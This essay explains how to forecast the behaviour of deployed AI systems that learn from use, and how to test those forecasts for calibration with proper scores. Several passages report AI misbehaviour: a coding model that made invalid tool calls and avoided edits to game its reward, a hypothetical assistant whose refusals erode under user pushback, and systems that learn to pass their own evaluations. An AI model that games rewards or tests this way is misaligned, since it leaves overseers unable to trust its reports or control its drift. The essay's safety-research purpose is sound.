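# Forecasting How Deployed Learning Systems Will Behave

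## Systems that change with use, and why their behaviour has to be forecast

Some AI systems keep changing after release because each interaction leaves something behind in the current conversation, in a stored note, or in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its outputs). A *learning system* is a deployed system whose later behaviour depends on its earlier interactions, while a *frozen system* carries nothing over from one interaction to the next. Most AI testing was developed for frozen systems. The developer tests the system and releases it, and the results describe it until the next version comes out. For a learning system, the results start to go out of date on the first day of use. Anyone who wants to know how it will behave next month has to forecast, which means assigning probabilities to what the system will be able to do and what it will tend to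 do.

For example, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, keeps a folder of notes that the model writes for each project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the notes record the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions that the code alone wouldn't reveal, and places to look for outside information. The feature is on by default. At the start of every session (a run of exchanges, or *turns*, that share one context), the program loads an index of the notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the model's text input. The model can open the longer notes when it needs them. A note stays until the user or the model edits or deletes it.

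The notes folder is empty on the day of installation. Suppose two teams install the same version that day and check their folders six months later. One team builds an online shop, and its copy's notes say to run the tests before each commit and to ask before changing the billing code. The other team does penetration testing, which means attacking computer systems with their owners' permission, and its copy's notes say that the user is an authorised tester who finds warnings about exploit code a nuisance. If both copies are asked for a working exploit of a known flaw, their answers will quite possibly differ, even though their weights are identical. The teams are invented, but the released system has this mechanism. Each copy, with its own history of users and tasks, is an *instance*, and the tests before release were not run on either of these instances.

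Fazl Barez works through a harder version in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The essay's imaginary assistant, CodeBot, updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. At release it refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. Nobody attacks CodeBot, but over six months it absorbs exploit techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Its refusals also weaken. Most people who push back on a refusal are legitimate users, so an update rule that rewards satisfied users teaches CodeBot to comply when users push back. Barez thinks that learning of this sort, at the scale of frontier models, is still some way off.

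### Three routes of change, and which of them have shipped

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning systems by whether the change occurs in the context, an external store, or the system's own parameters, mainly its weights. One product can combine all three.

Context is the running text of a session. Each user message and model reply becomes input for the next turn, so a model can behave quite differently at turn 40 than at turn 1. The effect ends with the session. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logged conversations, states that a model can improve its answer while a user's correction is in its context, but loses the improvement once the correction is gone. Chat assistants and agents all change in this way already.

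Stored memory lets a system change across sessions while its weights stay fixed, and it became a standard feature during 2026. ChatGPT's first memory feature, introduced in April 2024, mostly saved facts when users asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, which began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026. A background process builds a memory from many past chats and updates it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI built it for hundreds of millions of users and chat histories spanning several years.

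Coding tools also change with use. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that Copilot would keep facts about a code repository for individual subscribers on those plans unless they opted out. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that people who work on the same repository share those facts, so one person's session can change how the assistant later behaves for a colleague. Unused facts expire after 28 days, but successful use can restart that period, so the facts the assistant already relies on are the most likely to remain.

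Stored notes can greatly change how well an agent performs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced, as a research preview, a scheduled process that goes over an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory, with or without human review. Harvey, a legal AI company, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests of the feature. That figure comes from one customer and appears in a product announcement, so it may overstate the typical gain. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, also in preview, that uses records of agents in production to propose changes to their instructions, their skills and even the underlying model.

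Learning through changes to a model's weights is less settled. Frontier models run on fixed weights once they are in service, so, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The main technical obstacle to updating weights during use is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to overwrite old knowledge as it takes in new. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) illustrates the current state of research. It trains a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and checks whether every earlier fact remains usable as later ones arrive.

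Cursor, which makes a code editor, is the clearest exception. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day by Cursor's count, and learns from which suggestions users accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Composer, the company's coding agent. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction, converts users' responses into a reward, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

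Products are already slightly ahead of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who class weight changes after deployment as a research topic. The gap is small because Cursor makes its updates centrally, in batches, and tests each one before release. The start-up Trajectory comes closer to separate learners. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's customers connect an open-source model to their own applications, and the platform automatically retrains the model on data about how well it does there. Cursor's models still do not go as far as CodeBot, a single model whose weights change continuously as its many users work, with no test between updates.

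Systems may never need to update their weights to learn from use. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the argument that long contexts will be enough because six months of experience on the job could fit into a context window, though he doubts this. The outcome matters less for forecasting than one might expect, since an instance with six months of history in its context differs from what the developer tested even if its weights haven't changed.

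The documentation of deployed systems makes clear that they change, but how their behaviour changes as a result is much less clear. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite current models that become less accurate, or easier to talk out of their safeguards, as a session gets longer. For slower kinds of change, they rely on one-off training runs. In one, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model more likely to mention goblins. In another, training on a narrow set of bad behaviours produced misbehaviour in much broader settings. They argue that gradual, cumulative learning leaves more room for such side effects, which seems likely but is an inference from related cases.

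### State, output and profile

The formal picture in the paper is simple. The *state* of an instance after turn $t$ of session $s$, written $z_{s,t}$, is everything inside it that shapes its next output: context, memory, weights, settings. In each turn the instance receives an input $x$, produces an output $y$ and gets some feedback $r$ from its surroundings, such as a failed test or an annoyed reply. Write $U$ for the update rule, and

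$$y_{s,t} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}), \qquad z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}, y_{s,t}, r_{s,t}).$$

The system draws its output at random from a distribution that depends on both its state and the input. The answers to the same question in March and in September therefore come from two different distributions. In a frozen system, the state stays at $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$, so only the input matters. The routes of change differ in what survives the end of a session. If context is the only route, the state returns to $z_{0,0}$. With storage, the next session starts with the saved notes, and with weight updates, it starts with the altered model. $U$ can also involve chance, because in a product like Claude Code a language model writes the notes.

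Nobody can evaluate a state directly, because it has an enormous number of components, most of them meaningless on their own, and one product's state doesn't correspond to another's. Pacchiardi and colleagues borrow a solution from psychology, which describes a person by a few stable traits rather than by their genome and full biography. Their *behavioural profile*, $b_{s,t}$, is a short list of measured capabilities and propensities. A *capability* is something the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead or assisting with chemical synthesis. A *propensity* is what it tends to do under given conditions, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is. Mathematically, the profile is a projection of the state into far fewer dimensions. An instance's *trajectory* is the sequence of profiles it passes through.

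Even a perfect profile would give only the probabilities of different behaviours, because outputs are random draws. A perfect profile isn't available either, because nobody can fully define a construct like honesty, let alone measure it without error. Behaviour also depends on details that don't average into a trait and that matter a great deal in a few scenarios but hardly at all in others. For example, two instances may refuse the same share of dangerous requests and solve the same share of programming tasks, while only one has a production password in its notes and permission to deploy code. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify the password as factual knowledge and the permission as an affordance, and keep both separate from the profile.

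Many states share one profile but can lead to different behaviour later, a consequence of the projection that the paper leaves implicit. In week two, the shop's assistant and the penetration testers' assistant might score identically on every test, even though the notes that will later make them behave differently are already in place. A *forecaster* (the model or formula that produces the probabilities) that uses only the profile cannot account for this difference. That is the reason to start the forecast from the state, or from as much of it as is available.

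Feedback makes forecasting harder because a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Users react to what the system gives them, and an agent's choice of tool helps determine the input it receives next. The inputs and the update rule therefore can't be studied separately and combined afterwards, as they could be if the inputs were a fixed stream.

Two documented cases come from Cursor's training of its Composer model. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing falls sharply without intervention; they caught the problem through monitoring and changed the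 reward. In both cases the model's outputs determined which evidence reached the next update, so a forecaster could not treat the incoming data as independent of the model.

### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast, then, is a probability distribution over the profile $b_{s,t+h}$, given the present state $z_{s,t}$ and something about the inputs to come. The *horizon* $h$ counts turns here, and could as well count sessions or updates. "Something about the inputs" can mean two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. It can mean a stated sequence, $x_{1:h}$. Or it can mean a distribution $q$ over the sequences that are likely to turn up, in which case the forecast is a weighted average:

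$$P(b_{s,t+h} \mid z_{s,t}, q) = \sum_{x_{1:h}} q(x_{1:h})\, P(b_{s,t+h} \mid z_{s,t}, x_{1:h}).$$

In the online shop example, the event of interest is that after 20 more sessions the assistant complies with over a tenth of the requests for exploit code in a standard test. With made-up numbers, the probability of this is 40% if the 20 sessions are a security audit and 2% if they are ordinary shop work. The team has a 10% chance of being given the audit, so the forecast over likely inputs is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 6%.

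Both 40% and 6% can be right for the same instance on the same day. A manager deciding whether to give the audit to this assistant needs the 40% and the 2%. A provider that monitors thousands of instances without controlling their workloads needs the 6%. If no audit ever happens, the shop's own history can't show whether 40% was a good estimate. Testing it would require a controlled trial, in which a copy of the system goes through the audit sessions under observation. If the 6% is poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match the frequency observed across many similar shops, the error may lie in the estimate of how the assistant responds to an audit or in the estimate of how often audits occur.

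Feedback also complicates the formula. Once users react to outputs, no one can write down the next 20 inputs in advance, because the fifth depends on the system's answer to the fourth. A rule for how the user behaves has to replace the stated sequence of inputs, and $q$ has to become a model of the user.

Pacchiardi and colleagues add another forecasting target, the probability that the future profile will be one from which undesirable profiles develop more easily. This target is easy to overlook because an instance can behave impeccably at horizon $h$ and still have become much easier to push into undesirable behaviour.

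### One instance, or everything the system could become

A forecast concerns one deployed instance with its own history, whereas landscape characterisation, as it is known in the paper, maps how the product as a whole could develop. This mapping is done mostly before release, over many trial runs. It covers how often typical use leads to a bad profile, how much effort an adversary needs to get from a good profile to a bad one, and how far a capability can grow.

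At release, the forecast for a new instance under typical use is the base rate given by the map, just as a mortality table gives the estimate for a stranger. Forecasting is worth the extra effort only to the extent that an instance's own history moves the forecast away from that base rate.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prioritise the map or the forecasts depending on the threat. For drift under ordinary use, they put the map first because it gives the probability that normal work ends badly, and they use forecasts to flag the particular instances heading that way. For deliberate manipulation, they put forecasts first, because an attacker's inputs are atypical by design and the priority is to notice that a particular sequence is heading towards a bad outcome while it is still under way. This division seems sensible, but it relies most on the forecaster where its training data will be scarcest.

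### Retesting and filtering as alternatives

Cursor's practice is the best argument for retesting a system instead of forecasting its behaviour. The weights change as often as every five hours, and each time the company runs its test suites and checks for significant regressions before releasing the new version. Measuring the present system is more useful than predicting it. Pacchiardi and colleagues grant that a system learning well-defined tasks one after another can be fully tested after each step. Where one central model changes in batches and the developer can hold back a bad version, forecasting adds little beyond some earlier notice.

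The argument weakens as the number of instances grows. If 100 million users each have a stored memory that changes once a day, rerunning a modest test of 1,000 questions after every change would take 100 billion queries a day. That is 250 times the traffic that Cursor reports for Tab, and it ignores changes within each session. Some of the checks that would need repeating also aren't automatic. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights, argues that the real drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", because the benchmark report, the red-team review (experts trying to provoke bad behaviour) and any external sign-off all refer to one specific set of weights.

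Barez also warns in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that a system under constant evaluation learns from the evaluations and may learn to pass them. In principle, the tester can avoid this by copying the instance, switching learning off in the copy and testing that. Timing is a harder problem, because a retest detects a change after it has happened, and in a system that learns continuously there may be no gap between the change and its use.

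Output filters avoid the problem of scale because one filter can serve every instance. The case for them is that harm has to pass through an output, so a filter can work without information about how or why an instance has changed. A frozen filter also doesn't drift. This reasoning seems right for outputs that are bad in any context, such as toxic language, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want to keep filters for those. But they object that developers tune monitors on the released system. After the system has learned for months, a monitor may raise alarms over things the system now handles well and miss failures that didn't exist when developers set its thresholds.

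Filters handle one output at a time, so even a better-tuned filter would miss changes in a system's profile. Each of Composer's clarifying questions was reasonable for a coding assistant to ask, so there were no grounds for a filter to block it. The problem was how often Composer asked them. The same limit applies to an assistant that slowly loses skill, or one that becomes fluent in exploits while helping a security researcher with legitimate work.

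None of this establishes that forecasting works. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* is a position paper and tests no forecaster of its own. It also considers the possibility that every general-purpose learning system is too erratic to predict far ahead, and argues that only evidence can settle the question. A forecaster must at least beat the no-change forecast, which assumes that an instance will keep behaving as it did when last measured. That forecast takes no effort to make and may be hard to beat over short horizons.

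## What a calibrated forecast of behaviour must satisfy

Suppose a forecaster gives an instance a 6% chance of exceeding 5% harmful compliance within its next 20 sessions. Harmful compliance is the share of dangerous requests in a standard test that the instance carries out. Whether or not the instance exceeds 5%, that one outcome can't show whether 6% was the right probability, so a forecaster has to be tested on many forecasts together.

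The basic test is calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if the events to which it gives probability $p$ occur with relative frequency $p$. Write $Y = 1$ if the instance crosses the line, $Y = 0$ if it doesn't, and $\hat p$ for the stated probability. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

has to hold for every value of $p$ that the forecaster issues. About 6% of the instances given 6% should cross, and about 40% of those given 40%.

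Forecasters often fail this test even when their forecasts are informative. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the stated probability was under 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts ranked the occasions in roughly the right order, but the high probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

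### Numerical traits

Many entries in a behavioural profile are numbers, such as a coding score or the harmful-compliance rate. The forecast for such an entry is a distribution, with cumulative distribution function $F$. The simplest check is coverage, which means that 90% intervals should contain the measured value 90% of the time.

A fuller check is the probability integral transform, or PIT. It records where in the forecast distribution each outcome $x$ landed, $u = F(x)$, so an outcome at the forecast's 90th percentile gives $u = 0.9$. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution, and a histogram of the $u$ values should be flat. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how to interpret a histogram that isn't flat. A U shape usually means the distributions are too narrow,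 a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. The histogram also shows the coverage of every central interval. With 20 bars, for instance, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the 90% interval.

Forecasts of AI traits are compared with test results, which are noisy. If the true compliance rate is 5%, results from a test of 200 requests will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A forecaster that predicts the true rate perfectly but leaves out this noise will produce a U-shaped histogram.

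### Calibrated and useless

In the online-shop example, the invented odds of crossing the line are 40% for the one in ten instances that gets a security audit and 2% for the rest. Out of 1,000 instances, 40 of the 100 with an audit cross the line and so do 18 of the other 900, which makes the base rate 5.8%. A forecaster that gives every instance a 5.8% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which instances to watch.

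The same thing happens with numerical forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome depended on a current state plus noise. The ideal forecaster used the state, while the "climatological" forecaster issued the long-run distribution every time. Both produced flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the climatological intervals averaged 4.65 units wide and the ideal ones 3.29. A third forecaster, which picked at random each round among distributions that were too high, too low or too wide, also had a histogram that looked flat, although every forecast was wrong.

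Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts are sharp when they are concentrated, which means narrow intervals for numbers and probabilities near 0 or 1 for yes/no events. Sharpness is worthless as a goal in itself because, unlike calibration, it depends only on the forecasts, and anyone can issue narrow intervals.

### The Brier score and its three parts

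To rank forecasters one needs a single number that responds to both qualities. For yes/no events the usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome over $N$ forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Zero is perfect. (Brier summed the squares over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scores are twice as large.) If the forecaster uses $K$ distinct probabilities $P_k$, issues each one $n_k$ times and sees the event in a fraction $f_k$ of those cases, and if $\bar y$ is the overall base rate, the score splits exactly:

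$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and for the 1,000 instances it is 0.0546.

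| Forecaster | Forecast for the 100 audited | Forecast for the other 900 | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.0546 | 0.221 |
| Informed | 40% | 2% | 0 | 0.0130 | 0.0416 | 0.156 |
| Overconfident | 80% | 0% | 0.0164 | 0.0130 | 0.0580 | infinite |
| "Never" | 0% | 0% | 0.0034 | 0 | 0.0580 | infinite |

The overconfident forecaster separates the two groups as well as the informed one does, yet its Brier score is worse than the base rate's and no better than that of a forecaster that gives every instance 0%. Replacing each 80% with 40% and each 0% with 2% would turn it into the informed forecaster. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term equals the improvement from this kind of relabelling. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026)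 proves for proper scores in general that the best possible relabelling removes the miscalibration and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

Relabelling cannot help the base-rate forecaster. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution, which requires information. Here that information is the work schedule. In practice it would be whatever part of the instance's state and coming inputs the forecaster can access. Relabelling also requires enough past outcomes at each stated probability. Siegert warns that relabelling based on observed frequencies becomes problematic when there are nearly as many distinct probabilities as forecasts.

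Even an informed forecaster should expect a Brier score well above zero, because the outcome depends partly on chance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The paper defines the unpredictability of an AI system at horizon $h$ as the lowest expected score that any forecaster from a given family, with a given budget, can reach. A Brier score of 0.04 may therefore be poor for a rare event, even though 0.21 may be the best achievable score for a common one.

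### Why the scoring rule has to be proper

The square in the Brier score matters. Suppose that the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = q$, so the best policy is to state the true probability. With the absolute gap $|p - y|$ in place of the square, the expected score is $q + p(1 - 2q)$. For any $q$ below one half this is lowest at $p = 0$. A forecaster scored in that way does best by giving 0% to every event that is less likely than not, and that includes nearly every event a safety team would ask about.

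In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give a general definition under which a scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The idea addresses Brier's 1950 complaint that forecasters were "playing the system" instead of stating what they thought would happen.

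Proper scores matter as much for models as for human forecasters, because people fit models by optimising a score. Gneiting and Raftery compared scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from an ensemble, a set of five weather simulations, and their errors were about 1.5 times as large as the spread of the simulations implied, so the spread needed widening. When Gneiting and Raftery chose the widening factor by strictly proper scores, they got values from 1.6 to 2.4. When they used the predicted density at the observed value, an intuitive but improper score, the best factor was 0.05, which would have shrunk the spread to a twentieth of its size.

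Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome forecast as more likely occurred. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only whether each probability is above or below one half. In the table above, the base-rate, informed and "never" forecasters all have an accuracy of 94.2%.

### Rare events and the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score of a forecast is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened, and again lower is better. It too is strictly proper, but it penalises understating a small probability much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true risk is 1% and the forecaster states 0.1%, the expected Brier score rises by 0.00008, which is less than 1% of the correct forecast's expected score. The expected logarithmic score rises by 0.014, which is about a quarter of the correct forecast's.

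The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between probabilities, so it can favour a forecast of zero for a rare event. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that when an event's true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of a 10% event, for which a forecast of 0% beats one of 25%. The 25% forecast is off by a factor of 2.5, but the 0% forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten. Under the logarithmic score, the 25% forecast does better by an infinite margin.

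Whether that reversal is right depends on what people do with the forecasts. If an operator rolls back any instance whose forecast risk exceeds a threshold $\theta$, all that matters is which side of $\theta$ the forecast falls on. Gneiting and Raftery build on Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for yes/no events can be written as a weighted sum of the losses from such threshold decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives threshold $\theta$ the weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at a threshold of 1%. If a rollback does a hundredth of the harm it prevents, the sensible threshold is about 1%, so the logarithmic score's heavy weight on thresholds near 1% is roughly appropriate.

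Under the logarithmic score, a single event that happens after being forecast at 0% makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other 10,000 forecasts were. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that capping the penalty stops the score from rewarding honest forecasts. If the rule treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens, but still gives full credit when it doesn't, the best-scoring forecast for a sufficiently rare event is 0%. A safer fix is to forbid forecasts below 0.1%, so that the forecaster loses a little score each time the event doesn't happen. Reporting both scores seems wise, since a large disagreement between them usually means that a few forecasts were overconfident.

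### Each horizon, each group

The requirements so far apply equally to forecasts of rain. The statistical papers mostly test them on weather and simulated series, which don't change in response to their users. For learning systems, a single overall calibration figure can hide a lot of miscalibration.

Pooling forecasts across horizons can hide miscalibration at each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues ask for calibrated forecasts of the profile at horizon $h$, so each $h$ needs its own check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of crossing a threshold within 2 sessions and 5% within 20. If the true figures are 1% and 9%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when pooled in equal numbers, because the overestimate at the short horizon cancels the underestimate at the long one. A forecaster that covers several horizons must also be consistent, because an event can't be less likely within 20 sessions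 than within 2.

Averages over users can mislead in the same way. The 5.8% forecast is right for the whole population, but it is almost three times the true rate for the ordinary shops and about a seventh of the true rate for the audited ones. Gneiting and colleagues define a demanding standard, complete calibration, which requires every subsequence of the forecasts to be calibrated. Nobody can check every subset of a finite record, so a practical standard has to use groups chosen in advance, defined by type of user, kind of work, and which tools the instance can use.

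The high-risk cases should have their own check, because they are where someone will act and an average over all cases can hide serious failures there. Gneiting and Raftery compared ways of building 95% intervals for a series whose variability changes over time. In 100,000 forecasts, one method covered 94.98% of outcomes with an average width of 3.79, narrower than the 4.00 of intervals built from the true distribution. That method wins on coverage and average sharpness, but its average width is low because its intervals collapse to a single point when the series is most variable. The interval score, for which lower is better, penalises such misses by taking the width of each 95% interval and adding 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. The collapsing intervals scored 10.64 and the correct ones 9.55.

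"High-risk" must be defined by what was known at the time of the forecast, such as a stated probability above 20% or a history of security work. If we look only at the instances that later crossed the line, even correct forecasts of a rare event will seem too low. For example, the informed forecaster had given 2% to 18 of the 58 instances that crossed the line, and those forecasts were correct.

### All traits together

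A provider is likely to care whether anything at all goes wrong with an instance. Calibrating the forecast for each trait separately does not determine the chance of this. Suppose a profile has ten traits, each with a calibrated 2% risk of turning bad. The chance that at least one does is 2% if the same instances fail on all ten, $1 - 0.98^{10}$ (about 18%) if the traits are independent, and 20% if no instance fails on more than one.

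Assuming that failures are independent is a poor default. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite cases where narrow training had broad effects, which suggests that propensities can be correlated. Correlation would lower the chance of at least one failure towards 2% but raise the chance of many at once, which is probably the worse outcome.

The direct remedy is to treat "at least one trait turns bad" as an event in its own right and check its calibration like any other. A more general one is to have the forecaster generate whole future profiles, with all ten traits drawn together, and to score them with Gneiting and Raftery's energy score. In the version where lower is better,

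$$\text{ES} = E\lVert X - x \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2} E\lVert X - X' \rVert,$$

where $x$ is the profile measured later and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast profiles and the real one. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best strategy would be to predict a single profile with false certainty. Since the formula adds up distances across traits, someone has to decide how many points of coding skill equal one point of honesty, and the result depends on that choice. For a single trait the formula becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which is in the trait's own units and reduces to the absolute error if the forecast is a single number.

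### Beating the no-change forecast

A score means little until one knows what an effortless forecast would have scored on the same cases. The usual summary is the skill score,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the forecaster}}{\text{score of the reference}},$$

which is 0 for a forecaster that only matches the reference and 1 for a perfect one. Siegert argues that the base rate is often too weak a reference for anything with trends or persistence, and gives figures for 27 years of European summer temperatures. The weather model's average error, by the continuous ranked probability score, was 0.138 kelvin. Always issuing the historical distribution gave 0.22, and a forecast based on the previous summer gave 0.18. The model's skill is 37% against the first and 23% against the second.

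An instance's profile will presumably change even less over one more session than summers change from one year to the next, so the no-change forecast should be harder to beat than the base rate at short horizons. At long horizons, the base rate may be harder to beat. A fair test compares a forecast at each horizon with whichever of the two scores better.

The no-change forecast also has to be a probability. Without one, it gives 0% to any instance now below the line, which makes it the same as the "never" row of the table and too easy to beat on the logarithmic score. Gneiting and colleagues made a probabilistic version for wind speeds two hours ahead at a site in the US Northwest by taking the latest measurement and spreading it out by the no-change rule's 19 most recent errors. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 50% intervals covered 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals covered 89.2%. The equivalent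 for an AI system would be the instance's latest profile, spread out by the changes that similar instances have shown over the same horizon. A forecaster that can't beat this baseline has learned nothing useful from the instance's state.

### Fifty forecasts along one trajectory

Suppose that a forecaster makes a fresh 20-session forecast for one instance before each of 50 consecutive sessions. Neighbouring forecasts share 19 of their 20 sessions, so the 50 forecasts are not 50 independent tests. If the instance crosses the line only once, in session 30, that crossing counts as an event for all 20 forecasts made before sessions 11 to 30, even if the rate drops back at once.

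Overlap affects perfect forecasters too. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal forecasts made $k$ steps ahead can depend on each other up to $k-1$ steps apart, and that this dependence often hinders formal tests. At most three of the 50 forecasts cover stretches of sessions that don't overlap. Even those three aren't independent for an imperfect forecaster. If it is wrong about how a particular user's habits affect the assistant, it will probably make the same error in every stretch.

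A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If $n$ forecasts on one trajectory have errors with an average correlation $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 50$ and $\rho = 0.5$ that is about two. With $\rho = 0.1$ it is still fewer than nine. The simplest precaution is to count trajectories instead of forecasts, and to estimate error margins by resampling whole trajectories.

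Separate trajectories may not be independent either. Colleagues who share a repository's memory in Copilot share part of their assistants' state. When Cursor updates the weights behind its coding agent, every user gets the same change, so if a thousand users then see the same new behaviour, that is closer to one observation than to a thousand.

### How many cases a rare event needs

The rarer the event, the more independent cases it takes to catch a bad forecast. Suppose that a forecaster gives a set of instances 1% each and the true rate is 2%, so it understates the risk by half. The standard approximation for the number of cases needed to detect a true rate $p_1$ when the stated rate is $p_0$ is

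$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly rejecting a good forecaster at 5% in a two-sided test (one that looks for errors in both directions), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a bad one at 80%. With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $p_1 = 0.02$, the required sample is about 980 instances. The result then depends on whether about 10 or about 20 of them have bad outcomes. An exact calculation gives a sample about a tenth larger, because the approximation is rough when events are so few.

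The number of cases needed to tell two rates apart grows more than tenfold each time both rates fall tenfold. It takes about 86 cases to tell 20% from 10%, and about 9,900 to tell 0.2% from 0.1%. Even if 300 independent instances all stay below the threshold, that rules out only rates above 1%, at 95% confidence.

Small samples also distort comparisons between forecasters. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) finds in simulations that, with few cases, even perfect probabilities can by chance score worse than the base rate. A forecaster that scores worse than the no-change forecast on 40 trajectories may therefore still be the better one.

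These numbers apply to each check separately. A provider that wants to verify a 1% forecast in each of five user groups needs about 5,000 independent instances. The same instances can be used to check forecasts at several horizons, but more comparisons mean more false alarms. If the provider has 50 forecasts per trajectory with a correlation of 0.5, each trajectory counts as about two independent cases, so one such check takes 500 trajectories and 25,000 forecasts. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many in a day, provided it measures behaviour after making the forecast and does not intervene on the instances in between. A firm that runs 30 copies of an assistant will never collect that many, so it would have to rely on controlled trials or records pooled from other users of the same product.

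## Recording how behaviour changes in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, a tester lets copies of a system learn from arranged interactions and measures their behaviour along the way. This produces trajectories under known conditions, before real users have produced any. Each stretch of a trajectory can serve as a training example for a forecaster, with the state at the start, the inputs that followed and the profile at the end. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who call such trials sandboxes, want evaluators to run many of them in parallel, over many sessions. The trials published so far are smaller, and in several the testers measured behaviour only at the start and the end.

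### Copying the system

Copying an instance means copying its whole state, which is easy for an assistant whose only memory is a folder of notes. It is harder for OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs commands and edits files on its user's computer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms: the context, new notes, log files, edits to program code, edits to skill files, and edits to the "SOUL" file that holds their core instructions. A copy that lacks any of these may behave differently from the original.

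A tester can copy a learning system and give the copies different experiences from the same starting state. In the online-shop example, the tester could make 200 copies of the shop's assistant, put 100 through a 20-session security audit and give the other 100 ordinary work. The tester could then estimate the 40% and the 2% separately from the share of each group that crosses the line.

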